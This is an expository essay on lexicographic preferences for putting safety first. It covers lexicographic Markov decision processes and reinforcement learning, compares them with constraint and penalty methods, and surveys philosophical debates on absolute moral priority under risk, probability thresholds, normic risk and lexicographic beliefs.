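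A stronger axiom leads to a single discount factor, γ. For any two sequences *x* and *y*, it requires the agent to find two gambles equally good. The first gives the event followed by *x* with probability 1/(1 + γ) and otherwise gives *y*. The second swaps *x* and *y*. Under this axiom, the formula reduces to u = r + γ × u(the rest) on every level.

When one outcome is infinitely bad, the formula for a safe event that is not final is

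u₁ = u₁(the rest)

u₂ = (1 + u₁(the rest)) × r + γ × u₂(the rest).

Since u₁ is the probability of safety minus 1, the factor in front of *r* is the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe. For example, suppose a robot collects a reward of 10 and then faces a 10% risk of an accident before a final reward of 20. Without discounting, the rest of the sequence has the vector (−0.1, 18), so the whole sequence has the vector (−0.1, 0.9 × 10 + 18) = (−0.1, 27). The second component equals 0.9 × 30 because an accident also cancels the 10 already collected.

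### One policy for every starting state

*Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) notes that an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has a best policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this also holds for lexicographic rewards, and that a single such policy is best from every starting state.

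The proof works down the levels. For each state, we keep only the actions that are best on the first level. Every policy that uses only these actions does equally well on the first level, so the first level adds a fixed amount to the second level, which we can include in the second-level reward. The second level is now an ordinary process with fewer actions, and we repeat the step for each further level.

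The theorem assumes that all the diagonal entries of Γ are below 1. In the formula for one infinitely bad outcome, the first diagonal entry is 1 because a later accident is just as bad as an earlier one, so the theorem as stated does not cover the safety case that motivates it. If each trip has a fixed maximum number of steps and the state includes the number of steps left, we can work backwards from the last step to show that the conclusion still holds.

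A single reward is enough for a given starting state in a finite process where the theorem applies and all levels share one discount factor. Such a process has only finitely many fixed, non-random policies, and one of them is the lexicographic choice, so applying R/d to these policies gives a finite weight that selects it. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) relies on a similar fact for long-run average costs, where the policies form a polytope (a polygon in any number of dimensions) whose corners are the non-random ones.

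A large enough weight may be hard to find. With 20 states and 4 actions there are about 1.1 trillion deterministic stationary policies, and the smallest gap between their values may be tiny. But a large weight need not make the calculation slow. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) explains that we can write a discounted process as a linear programme, and that the solving time grows polynomially with the number of digits in its parameters. Multiplying the weight by a thousand adds only three digits.

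### Ranking all policies

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that for any fixed, non-random policy, some reward function makes that policy optimal. However, a single reward function usually can't rank all policies lexicographically. They prove that if any single reward function reproduces a ranking of policies based on several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. No weighted sum reproduces the lexicographic ranking, except in degenerate cases, such as when the rewards all rank policies in the same order. As with lotteries, this is because a policy that randomises between two actions can differ from another by an arbitrarily small amount on the first level.

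The full ranking of policies matters because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment. Skalse and Abate argue that a reward function should therefore also compare the imperfect policies that an algorithm may end up with. A weight that makes the right policy optimal may still rank a slightly more dangerous policy above a safer one.

A fixed weight can miss the optimum if the order of the levels changes from state to state. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, construct a four-state process in which staying is always the right action. In two of the states, the agent stays only if the weight on the first reward is exactly one third and ties are broken in favor of staying. In the other two, the weight has to be two thirds, so no single pair of weights works in all four states.

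### Constraints and penalties

Engineers often use one of two other methods to put safety first. They may set a limit on risk and maximise reward within it, or they may subtract a penalty for risk from the reward. The penalty method is equivalent to using a finite weight on safety. For the three routes, the methods give the following choices:

| Method | Setting | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Risk at most 5% | None |
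| Constraint | Risk at most 15% | C |
| Constraint | Risk at most 20% | B |
| Penalty | Weight 100 | B |
| Penalty | Weight 600 | C |
| Penalty | Weight 50,000 | A |
| Lexicographic | None needed | A |

The lexicographic method does not require the designer to choose a number. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) recommends it when someone wants a policy to be as safe as possible but does not know how safe it can be. In this example, no policy meets a risk limit of 5%, and a limit of 15% lets the agent take more risk than it has to. The drawback is that the lexicographic agent accepts a reward of 1 instead of 40 to avoid an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives that cannot be traded off may be less common in practice.

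With a constraint, choosing at random can also give a higher expected reward than any single route that meets the limit. If the limit is 15%, the best single route is C, with a reward of 40. An agent that takes B with probability 0.55 and C otherwise has a total risk of just under 15% and an expected reward of 45.5. Shakerinava and colleagues note that in constrained processes the best fixed policy may also depend on where the agent starts.

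They attribute both differences to the axioms. Lexicographic preferences violate only continuity, whereas constrained preferences also violate independence. For example, an agent with a 15% limit on risk prefers C to B because B exceeds it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the trip happens. The risk of B falls to 9.5%, which is allowed, and its expected reward is 25, compared with 20 for C. The agent now prefers B, which violates independence because we only mixed both routes with the same chance of staying at home.

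### Allowing some slack

Wray and colleagues find strict lexicographic order too rigid for many uses, so they add slack, a small loss the agent may accept on a higher level to gain on a lower one. Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, first computes the best first-level value for each state. It then keeps every action whose value is within a small margin of the best and repeats this on the next level with the actions it kept.

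If the agent loses at most η per step and the discount factor is γ, its total discounted loss is at most η + γη + γ²η + …, which equals η/(1 − γ). To keep the total loss within δ, Wray and colleagues therefore set the margin per step to (1 − γ)δ. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 10, the margin is 1.

The algorithm was tested on road maps of ten American cities, for a car that can drive itself on main roads. If the driver is alert, the car first minimises travel time, with a slack of 10 seconds. If the driver is tired, it first minimises the driver's time at the wheel. The algorithm took 12% longer than a weighted sum on the same processor for the largest map, New York, and about four times as long for Austin. When the order of levels changes between states, as it does here, the proof that the algorithm converges needs an extra assumption about how errors spread between groups of states.

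Slack gives up some of the advantages of a strict lexicographic order. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) describe an agent with two paths to a goal. Path A costs 0 on the first level and 1 on the second, and path B costs 1 and 0. With a slack of 0.3, the only non-random policy allowed is to take path A, which has a second-level cost of 1. An agent that takes path B with probability 0.3 stays within the slack and lowers its expected second-level cost to 0.7. Finding the best non-random policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Miura and colleagues also report that a margin at each step rules out too many actions and can produce policies arbitrarily worse than the best.

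An alternative is to solve a series of constrained problems: minimise the first cost, then minimise the second while keeping the first within an allowed slack of its minimum, and so on for the remaining costs. Each limit is based on a result the agent can achieve, so there is always a solution, whereas limits that a designer sets by hand may leave none.

Because the slack is measured from the best available value, adding an option can also change the choice between two others. With a slack of 0.5 percentage points of risk, the robot may choose any route with up to 10.5% risk, so it takes C. If we add a route with 9.55% risk and no reward, the limit drops to 10.05%. This rules out C, so the robot takes A.

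### Learning by trial and error

A reinforcement-learning agent has to learn the probabilities and rewards from experience. Skalse and colleagues give two kinds of lexicographic algorithm for this. One kind estimates the long-run value of each action on each level. It keeps the actions whose first-level estimates are within a tolerance τ of the best, then compares those on the second level, and so on. It converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, the learning rates are suitable, and τ is smaller than every gap between the values of two actions.

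This is the same difficulty as with finite weights, because nobody knows the smallest gap before learning starts. But Skalse and colleagues also guarantee that, for any tolerance τ, the eventual loss on each of the first two levels is at most τ/(1 − γ).

The other kind of algorithm adjusts the parameters of a policy directly, usually those of a neural network. It improves the second level while keeping the first close to its best value so far. Each step uses a weighted sum of the levels, but the algorithm raises a level's weight when that level gets worse, so the designer does not have to choose the weights.

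Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained methods in three simulated environments. In a grid with dangerous squares, their value-based algorithm was the safest but earned no reward, while their two policy-based ones earned the most reward among algorithms with similar safety. At a busy road junction, every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random, but the lexicographic ones still learned to reach their destination more often, which the researchers call failing gracefully. This is worrying if the first level is safety, because an agent that has not learned to avoid collisions gets better at everything else. The algorithms' guarantees also apply only to the final policy, not to safety during learning.

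More recent work extends these methods. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, study agents whose order of objectives depends on the context. *LPPG-RL* (2025) handles continuous states and actions by looking for policy changes that respect the higher levels, without hand-set weights. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) combines costs that add up along a path with costs that depend only on the worst moment. The state has to record the worst moment so far because it affects later choices.

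*LexiSafe* (2026) trains agents in phases, first on safety and later on reward. In a driving task with separate costs for crashes and speeding, it met the limit on whichever cost came first before turning to the next. The experimenters also trained a standard algorithm on a weighted sum, using a range of weights on crashes. Raising the weight did not reliably reduce violations, and no weight they tried made the agent as safe as the phased method. This is consistent with the result that a large enough weight works in a finite process, because that result assumes the algorithm finds the best policy for the weighted reward.

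## Handling tiny chances of the worst outcome

An agent that compares expected utilities level by level doesn't need a weight for safety, but any difference in risk on the first level, however small, decides its choice. Philosophers have argued about this mainly in connection with moral rules, usually using the example of one life weighed against any number of headaches.

### A life against any number of headaches

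Many people think that it would be wrong to kill an innocent person to spare others a mild headache, however many others there are. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) cites the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who found this principle "obviously true". The principle covers choices whose results are certain, and problems arise when we add risk.

Suppose first that a single utility function represents the principle and that each headache lowers utility by the same amount. A death must then have a utility of minus infinity, because enough headaches would outweigh any finite loss.

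Suppose a doctor's patient will die without treatment. Each of three medicines cures the disease, but the first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance and the third a 1 in 10 million chance. The doctor should obviously choose the third. But if death has a utility of minus infinity, all three medicines have the same expected utility as no treatment, because minus infinity times any positive probability is still minus infinity. A rule that permits every action with the highest expected utility therefore permits all four options.

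Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, calls this the permissiveness problem. Others had called it paralysis, meaning that every option is wrong, but a rule that tells us to maximise something always permits at least one option. Assigning death infinite disutility also makes two deaths no worse than one.

Using a vector avoids both faults. We represent a death as (−1, 0) and a headache as (0, −1). The three medicines get (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.0000001, 0), and leaving the patient untreated gets (−1, 0), so the third medicine ranks first. Two deaths get (−2, 0), which is worse than one death.

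The vector still gives a strange answer in everyday cases. Suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers carries a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. The drive gets (−0.0000001, 0) and staying at home gets (0, −1). Staying at home ranks higher because its first number is higher, and this would be true even if a billion people needed the painkillers. Smith calls this the problem of risk.

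### Two small risks that add up

Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that the problem affects every theory that gives one consideration absolute priority over another. Such a theory has three ways to treat an action that has some probability of violating the higher consideration.

A lexicographic view can forbid any risk of the worst outcome, however small. Elizabeth Anscombe held that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. If that ban also covers any chance of punishing an innocent person, no court may convict anyone, because evidence never makes guilt completely certain.

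A lexicographic theory can apply its ban only when the violation is certain. This has no absurd consequences, but hardly anything is certain, so the ban would almost never affect a real decision.

Or it can set a threshold, such as 5%, and let large enough benefits justify any risk below it. This seems the most sensible answer, but it runs into trouble when risks are combined. On the blog Fake Nous, Huemer imagines two defendants who each have a 4% chance of being innocent. A court with a 5% threshold is allowed to punish either of them. But if their cases are independent, the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%, so the court is not allowed to punish both.

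Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, had already raised this problem with a case about two skiers. (Michael Smith is a different philosopher from Martin Smith.) Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and we can stop each only by shooting them. Under the moral theory they consider, we should kill deliberate attackers but never people who endanger others by accident, and we don't know which kind the skiers are. If each has a 4% chance of being an accidental threat, a 5% threshold permits each shot considered separately but not the two together.

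One could reply that we should judge each action separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives Jackson and Smith's answer, in which a marksman is good enough to hit both skiers with one bullet. Shooting them would then be one action with a risk of 7.84%. It is hard to believe that using one bullet instead of two makes killing both wrong.

As Huemer states the principle, if it is right to do A whether or not we do B, and right to do B whether or not we do A, then it is right to do both. A bomb technician might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. This does not refute the principle, because cutting the red wire is wrong if the technician also cuts the blue one, so the "whether or not" condition is not met.

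A defender of thresholds can deny that small risks are independent in this sense, and apply the threshold to a person's whole series of actions. Huemer replies that this would shut down the courts after all. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is 0.005%. After 1,026 such convictions, the chance that it has punished at least one innocent person exceeds 5%. If we count each juror's risks separately, a juror who has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence must be about 99% sure of guilt next time, while a new juror needs to be only 95% sure.

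Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed in 2008 to apply the threshold to each possible victim instead. Both skiers then face a risk below 5%, so we may shoot both. Huemer tests this idea with three ways to end a war, using a threshold of 10%:

- Shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian.
- Bomb a building that holds 500 people, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent.
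- Let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

The rule forbids only the first option, because only it exposes a particular person to a risk above 10%. Yet the expected number of innocent deaths is about 0.1 for the first option, 50 for the second and a million for the third. The combination problem also returns if several small risks fall on the same person.

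The plain vector method doesn't have the combination problem, because it has no threshold. It adds up the risks and forbids both actions if there is a safer alternative. The problem arises when people add a threshold because the method is too cautious without one.

### Do lower levels ever count?

Staying at home is not perfectly safe either. The friend might slip in the kitchen, or going out might save the driver from a gas leak. In practice, the two options carry small risks that almost certainly differ in some decimal place, and the vector method selects the option with the smaller risk. The headache would matter only if the risks were exactly equal. This objection is stronger than the pharmacy example alone because it implies that an agent who puts lives first would practically never have a reason to relieve a headache for its own sake.

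Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, addresses the problem of tiny chances for a view that puts preventing extreme suffering before preventing mild suffering. One answer is that if we have no idea how an action will affect extreme suffering, the expected effects are equal and we can decide based on mild suffering. This requires complete ignorance, though, because even a slight reason to expect an effect in one direction makes the expected effects unequal.

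Vinding argues that relieving mild suffering helps on the first level. If we ignore it, we may learn to ignore worse suffering, and people who seem to be in mild distress may be suffering terribly. Severe depression may not be obvious to others, and patients who wake up during anaesthesia can look unconscious.

This can reverse priorities when the groups differ in size. Suppose we can help either a billion small animals, each with a 10% chance of being capable of extreme suffering, or a million larger ones, each with a 51% chance. The expected number capable of it is 100 million in the first group, almost 200 times the 510,000 in the second, so the small animals take priority even though each of them probably cannot suffer in that way.

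These arguments show that a lexicographic agent need not neglect people with headaches, and may often act much like an agent who makes trade-offs. They don't show that the lower level itself affects the agent's choices. The agent helps the friend because the headache might be something worse, or because helping is a good habit. If it knew that neither was true, it would go back to comparing tiny differences in the probability of the worst outcome.

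Ties become common if we treat lotteries that differ only slightly on the first level as equal there. Engineers do this when they allow slack in planning problems, and philosophers do it when they ignore risks below a threshold.

### Leaving out improbable outcomes

Lee-Stronach keeps the vector but removes unlikely possibilities before calculating. In the main example, an official must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Public safety is on the first level and passengers' enjoyment on the second. If the official raises the limit, there is a 0.1% chance that pedestrians will be careless, which gives (−1000, 1), and otherwise the result is (0, 1). If the official keeps the limit, there is a 45% chance of carelessness, which gives (−2, −1), and otherwise the result is (0, −1).

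The expected vectors are (−1, 1) for raising the limit and (−0.9, −1) for keeping it, so the official must keep it. Lee-Stronach's rule drops any possibility that is too improbable compared with the most probable one, for instance one with odds below 1 to 99. The odds of carelessness after raising the limit are 1 to 999, so the official ignores it and treats the result as (0, 1). The 45% chance after keeping the limit is too large to ignore, so raising the limit ranks first.

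Critics objected that any threshold is arbitrary. Lee-Stronach replies that it can vary with the situation, and that the right one is the one that would give the highest expected vector if the official always followed it. People have limited time and make mistakes with tiny probabilities, so they do better on the first level by concentrating on the real dangers. This is a good reason for a busy official, but Lee-Stronach later concedes that a more capable agent could account for every probability without mistakes. For such an agent the best threshold is zero, and the pharmacy problem arises again.

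Lee-Stronach replies to the combination problem that a theory must first settle how to divide up the possibilities, and that the rule then cannot contradict itself. In the case of the two defendants, the verdict depends on this division. There is a 92.16% chance that both are guilty, a 3.84% chance that only the first is innocent, and a 3.84% chance that only the second is. Suppose the court ignores any possibility whose odds relative to the most probable one are below 1 to 19, which corresponds to a 5% threshold. If the court lists the two cases of a single innocent defendant separately, each has odds of 1 to 24, so the court ignores both cases and punishes both defendants. If it lists "at least one is innocent" as a single possibility, the odds are about 1 to 12, and the court can't ignore it.

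Lee-Stronach thinks we have to make this choice on moral grounds. If we care about whether particular people bear an unfair share of a risk, we should list people separately. For a danger that threatens everyone alike, such as a nuclear accident, the total may be what matters.

Smith uses a fixed probability threshold, called a *de minimis* threshold. The idea is that a headache matters morally once we have taken appropriate precautions against loss of life, and these precautions need not be perfect. For each action, we leave out the outcomes whose probability is below the threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and compare vectors as before.

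If the threshold is 1 in 5 million, the 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy falls below it. Driving therefore gets (0, 0), which is better than the (0, −1) of staying at home. Smith concludes only that we may drive, and leaves open whether we may also take the tiny risk seriously and stay at home.

The agent should keep track of the outcomes it ignores, because new information can make them more probable. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes with probabilities of 99%, 0.99% and 0.01%, and the threshold is 0.1%, so the agent ignores the last. It then learns that the first outcome will not happen. The other two now have probabilities of 99% and 1%, so the ignored outcome is ten times as probable as the threshold. Smith therefore builds the threshold into the decision rule. Lee-Stronach instead removes improbable outcomes from the description of the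 problem, so the description lacks the information needed to bring them back.

### The poisoned pills

Smith's next example shows how fragile the threshold is. A pile holds 10 million pills that look the same. One is poisoned and the others are painkillers. If we give the friend with the headache a pill picked at random, the chance of poisoning them is 0.0000001. This is below the threshold of 0.0000002, so we may do it.

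If ten of the pills are poisoned, the chance of poisoning the friend is 0.000001. This is five times the threshold, so we should not hand one over. But we could instead list ten outcomes, one for each poisoned pill. Each has a probability of 0.0000001, which is below the threshold, so we may ignore them all and hand over a pill. Whether the action is right therefore depends on how we list the outcomes.

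Grouping equally bad outcomes does not fully fix the list. It treats the ten poisonings as one outcome, so the action counts as wrong. But suppose the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people, and so on up to ten. No two of these outcomes are equally bad, so we list them separately and ignore them all. The action is now permissible, even though the expected number of deaths has risen from 0.000001 to 0.0000055.

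Another policy is to describe outcomes in as much detail as possible, which means listing each painkiller separately too. The list then has 10 million outcomes, each with a probability of 0.0000001, and the rule ignores all of them. No outcomes are left to average, and scaling up the remaining probabilities means dividing zero by zero. Smith calls this collapse. It can happen with any action if we can always divide a possibility into less probable ones, for instance by specifying the exact time at which it happens.

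Lee-Stronach's odds rule cannot ignore every outcome, because it always keeps the most probable one. But Smith shows that its answers still depend on how we divide up the outcomes. We can leave any one outcome undivided and split the others so finely that the rule ignores them all. The rule then treats handing over a pill as perfectly safe if the undivided outcome is getting one particular painkiller, but as certain to kill if it is getting one particular poisoned pill.

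Ordinary expected utility and the plain vector method don't have this problem. If we divide an outcome into parts, the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole, and their contributions to the average add up to the contribution of the whole.

### Abnormal instead of improbable outcomes

Smith proposes using probabilities to calculate the averages, but a different measure, normic risk, to decide which risks we may ignore. Normic risk depends on how much explanation an outcome would need if it happened. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car kills someone on a short trip, something must have gone wrong, such as the brakes failing or the driver fainting. If we take a pill at random from a pile and it turns out to be the one poisoned pill, there is nothing further to explain.

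Each possibility gets a rank of 0 if it is normal and a higher whole number the more abnormal it is. The rank of "A or B" is the lower of the two ranks, because explaining the easier one is enough. So if we divide a possibility into finitely many parts, at least one part has the same rank as the whole. Suppose someone spends an hour without protection in a quarantine ward and has an 80% chance of catching the disease. The chance of catching it in any particular second may be about 1 in 4,500. If we ignored every chance below some threshold, we could end up ignoring infection in each second, and so in the whole hour. By Smith's measure, infection in any one second is as normal as infection during the hour.

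The agent now ignores only outcomes above some rank of abnormality. We pick some pill, so at least one pick has rank 0. All 10 million pills are equally normal picks, so they all have rank 0 and the agent can't ignore any of them. If one pill is poisoned, the vector for handing over a pill is (−0.0000001, 0), which is worse than (0, −1).

| Rule | Drive to the pharmacy | One poisoned pill | Ten poisoned pills |
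|---|---|---|---|
| Vector method | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Threshold of 1 in 5 million, all poisonings as one outcome | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Same threshold, each poisoned pill listed separately | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Same threshold, every pill listed separately | Permitted | No answer | No answer |
| Abnormality | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

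Dividing outcomes can still change some of the answers, because part of a normal outcome may be abnormal. But Smith proves that every description of a decision has a more detailed version whose answers stay the same however much further the outcomes are divided.

Smith also uses abnormality to answer a standard argument for continuity. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson point out that many people would refuse any gamble that risked their life for 10 dollars, yet would cross a street to pick up a 10-dollar note they had dropped. If only probabilities matter, these people are inconsistent. Smith replies that being run over while crossing carefully would be abnormal but losing a gamble would not, so people can consistently refuse the gamble and cross the street.

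A drawback of the rule is that it can forbid the safer of two actions. It permits a drive with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, but forbids handing over a pill from a pile in which one in a billion is poisoned, even though the pill is a hundred times less likely to kill. The rule distinguishes the two by which death would need more explaining, and that difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants fewer people to die.

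The rule can also permit us to ignore outcomes that are very likely. Smith concedes this and finds it troubling, but notes that we can set a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and that the rule never requires us to ignore such outcomes. By the formula for "A or B", if a fatal accident is abnormal on each of 70 million drives, then "at least one of these drives is fatal" is just as abnormal. An authority deciding whether to permit all the drives may therefore ignore this outcome, although its probability is 99.9% if each drive has an independent 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. The rule avoids the combination problem because combining abnormal risks never produces a normal one, but it also removes the reason for worrying about large numbers of small risks.

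### A threshold from stochastic dominance

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney looks for a non-arbitrary threshold. The argument uses only stochastic dominance, applied to how valuable each option may turn out to be.

Suppose you have a ticket for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house at the same time. Keeping a promise is worth plus infinity and breaking one minus infinity. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting 5. With a 50% chance that you made the promise, the chances of reaching each value are:

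| Value of at least | −∞ | 5 | 20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Game | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting dominates the game. If the chance that you made the promise is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 49% chance, so neither dominates. The threshold is therefore exactly 50%, and it follows from the comparison, so nobody had to choose it. It falls to 40% if there is a one in three chance that your team will lose and the game will be worth −10.

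Tarsney admits that 50% is far too lax for serious wrongs, since a judge should not convict someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats 50% as a minimum that stricter principles can raise. Tarsney also reports that the threshold can come arbitrarily close to zero if we are also very uncertain about the background value of all our options.

Without such background uncertainty, dominance sets no limit on how risky the drive can be. Dominance works in the promise case because painting has a chance of an infinitely good result. But staying at home with the friend guarantees a headache, while driving offers some chance that nobody dies and the headache goes away. Staying at home would therefore not dominate driving even if the drive had a 99% chance of killing someone.

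Tarsney's answer to the combination problem is to judge each choice on its own, and to judge a combination only by the choices that it contains. You may shoot both skiers if you may shoot each of them. If you can hit both with one bullet but could also shoot them separately, you still face two choices, although you carry them out with one movement. But if the only options are to hit both or neither, there is just one choice, with a risk of 7.84%, and a 5% threshold forbids it. Tarsney accepts this as a real cost, and defends it with a series of cases that starts from a modest risk:

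1. You may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten.
2. A thousand people may each do this independently, with different people at risk. At least one innocent person will almost certainly die.
3. One person may do it a thousand times in a lifetime.
4. That person may do it a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
5. That person may press a master button that does the same thing.
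6. That person may press the master button even if there are no separate buttons.
7. That person may press it even if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
8. That person may press it even if they know the names of the ten.

The last step permits killing ten innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolute ban rules out. Anyone who accepts the first case and rejects the last must reject a step in between, although no single step seems to matter. Tarsney thinks the sixth step is the least implausible to reject, because it combines several choices into one.

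### Letting the lesser good level off

The remaining repair, which Lee-Stronach calls the bounded approach, keeps ordinary expected utility but drops the assumption that every headache is equally bad. If the first headache has a utility of −1, the second adds −1/2, the third −1/4 and so on, the total never reaches −2. A death with a utility of −2 or lower is then worse than any number of headaches. The worker's utility function m/(m + 10,000) works the same way, ranking sure outcomes lexicographically while still satisfying continuity.

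A utility of −2 for a death is not low enough in practice, because it would justify any risk of death below 50% to relieve one headache. If we choose −2,000,000 instead, the drive to the pharmacy lowers expected utility by 0.2, which is less than the 1 we gain by relieving the headache, so we may go. A 1 in a million risk of death lowers expected utility by 2, which relieving any number of headaches cannot outweigh. The utilities determine the limit of acceptable risk, and dividing the outcomes doesn't change it.

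In a more serious example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, the value of saving lives never exceeds 100 and killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000. Killing one person for certain is then wrong no matter how many others it saves, but running a risk of up to 10% of killing someone is permissible if it saves enough people.

One objection is that bounded value treats people unequally. The twentieth person's headache hurts as much as the first person's, but relieving it counts about half a million times less. Smith considers this the most obvious drawback.

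The combination problem also arises again here. Suppose ten friends have headaches and each needs a separate drive. Taken on its own, each drive loses 0.2 and gains 1. But all ten drives lose 2 and relieve headaches that are together worth just under 2, so making all ten is worse than making none.

Lee-Stronach describes the same difficulty with a donor who has 1,000 dollars to give. One charity reliably cures headaches, and a gift to it is worth about 5. The other has a 1% chance of saving a life, which is worth 10, so its expected value is 0.1. The donor gives to the headache charity and then receives another 1,000 dollars. If the donor takes into account the headaches already cured, curing more is worth only about 0.001, and the donor should now try to save a life. If the donor ignores them, the donor should give to the headache charity again.

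Neither way of counting works well. If the count restarts with every choice, paying in monthly instalments is better than paying the same sum at once, because the headaches cured by each instalment get the high value of the first ones. If it never restarts, the value of curing a headache today may depend on how many headaches people have cured throughout history.

### Fanaticism

The pharmacy problem is part of a wider debate about fanaticism, which means basing our choices on tiny probabilities of extremely good or bad results. Pascal's wager is the classic case. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the plain vector method "implausibly fanatical" because it requires us to minimise the probability of violating a moral constraint, whatever else we must give up. Huemer imagines a person who thinks that producing great art has absolute priority over greatly improving the lives of any number of poor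 people. Almost anyone would have some chance, however small, of producing a masterpiece if we paid them to try, so on this view all charitable money would go to art.

Moral uncertainty makes the problem harder to avoid. Someone who thinks absolute moral rules are probably mistaken may still give them a small probability of being correct. If that person represents the rules by infinite values and maximises expected value, the rules decide every choice to which they apply. Tarsney adds that every option probably has some chance of fulfilling an absolute duty and some chance of violating one. Its expected value is then the sum of plus infinity and minus infinity, which is undefined.

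Most of the repairs give up some sensitivity to small probabilities or to large stakes. An agent with a probability threshold ignores any chance below it, however high the stakes. Bounding value limits the stakes, which makes an agent very cautious near the upper limit. Suppose the value of saving lives cannot exceed 100 and the agent has already saved enough people to reach 99. It would refuse to take a 2% risk of losing them all to save any number of others, because the expected loss is 1.98 and it can gain at most 1.

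Huemer recommends giving up absolute priority. If violating a rule for certain has a finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of violating it has a weight of *p* × *W*, and large enough benefits can outweigh it. This permits the drive and avoids both the collapse and the combination problem, but it still leads to fanaticism if the value of the lesser good has no upper limit. If a death is as bad as a billion headaches, a one-in-a-billion chance of curing 10 billion billion headaches is worth 10 billion headaches, so it would justify an act that is certain to kill someone.

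## Comparing actions when beliefs are ranked lexicographically

The driver on the way to the pharmacy knew that the risk of killing someone was 1 in 10 million, but agents usually aren't given such a number. The result of an action depends on the state, meaning all the facts the agent is unsure about, and the agent has to judge how likely each state is.

In 1963, the statistician Frank Anscombe and the economist Robert Aumann gave conditions under which expected utility applies. In their theory, an action assigns a lottery to each state. Suppose an agent's preferences between actions satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the agent is not indifferent between all actions, and its tastes are the same in every state. The agent then acts as if it maximized expected utility with one utility function and one probability distribution over states, which represents its belief.

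A worker who puts health first has a ranked list of utility functions. An agent can instead have one utility function and a ranked list of beliefs. These two kinds of agent treat unlikely disasters in opposite ways.

### States with probability zero

Suppose a worker can choose between two helmets. They work equally well in ordinary conditions, but only helmet B protects against a freak accident that the worker is certain will not happen. Being unharmed has utility 1 and being harmed has utility 0. With ordinary conditions listed first and the accident second, helmet A gives utilities (1, 0) and helmet B gives (1, 1). The worker assigns these two states probabilities (1, 0), so both helmets have an expected utility of 1 and the worker may take either.

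Helmet B weakly dominates helmet A, meaning that it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Taking helmet A seems careless, and many theorists hold that a rational agent never chooses a weakly dominated action, a requirement called admissibility. The worker also cannot use expected utility theory to work out what to believe if the accident happens, because updating on an event with probability zero would mean dividing by zero.

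Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, attribute both problems to the fact that an agent who gives a state probability zero is indifferent to what happens in it. Giving every state a positive probability would solve both problems, but they find this too restrictive, because in some equilibria each player is certain what the other will do and so must give the other's remaining actions probability zero.

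They give the agent a list of beliefs instead. Here the worker's first belief is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). Each helmet gets one expected utility per belief:

- Helmet A has 1 under the first belief and 0 under the second, so its vector is (1, 0).
- Helmet B has 1 under both beliefs, so its vector is (1, 1).

The worker takes helmet B. But if helmet B were slightly less comfortable and had utilities of (0.999, 0.999), its vector would also be (0.999, 0.999), and the worker would take helmet A. The accident is infinitely less likely than ordinary conditions, so how the helmets do in an accident matters only if they are tied in ordinary conditions.

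### The axiom that changes

The agent computes each action's expected utility under its first belief, its second belief and so on, always with the same utility function, and compares the resulting vectors lexicographically. Blume and colleagues prove that an agent behaves this way exactly when it satisfies Anscombe and Aumann's axioms with a weaker form of continuity, which applies only when the three actions being compared differ in only one state.

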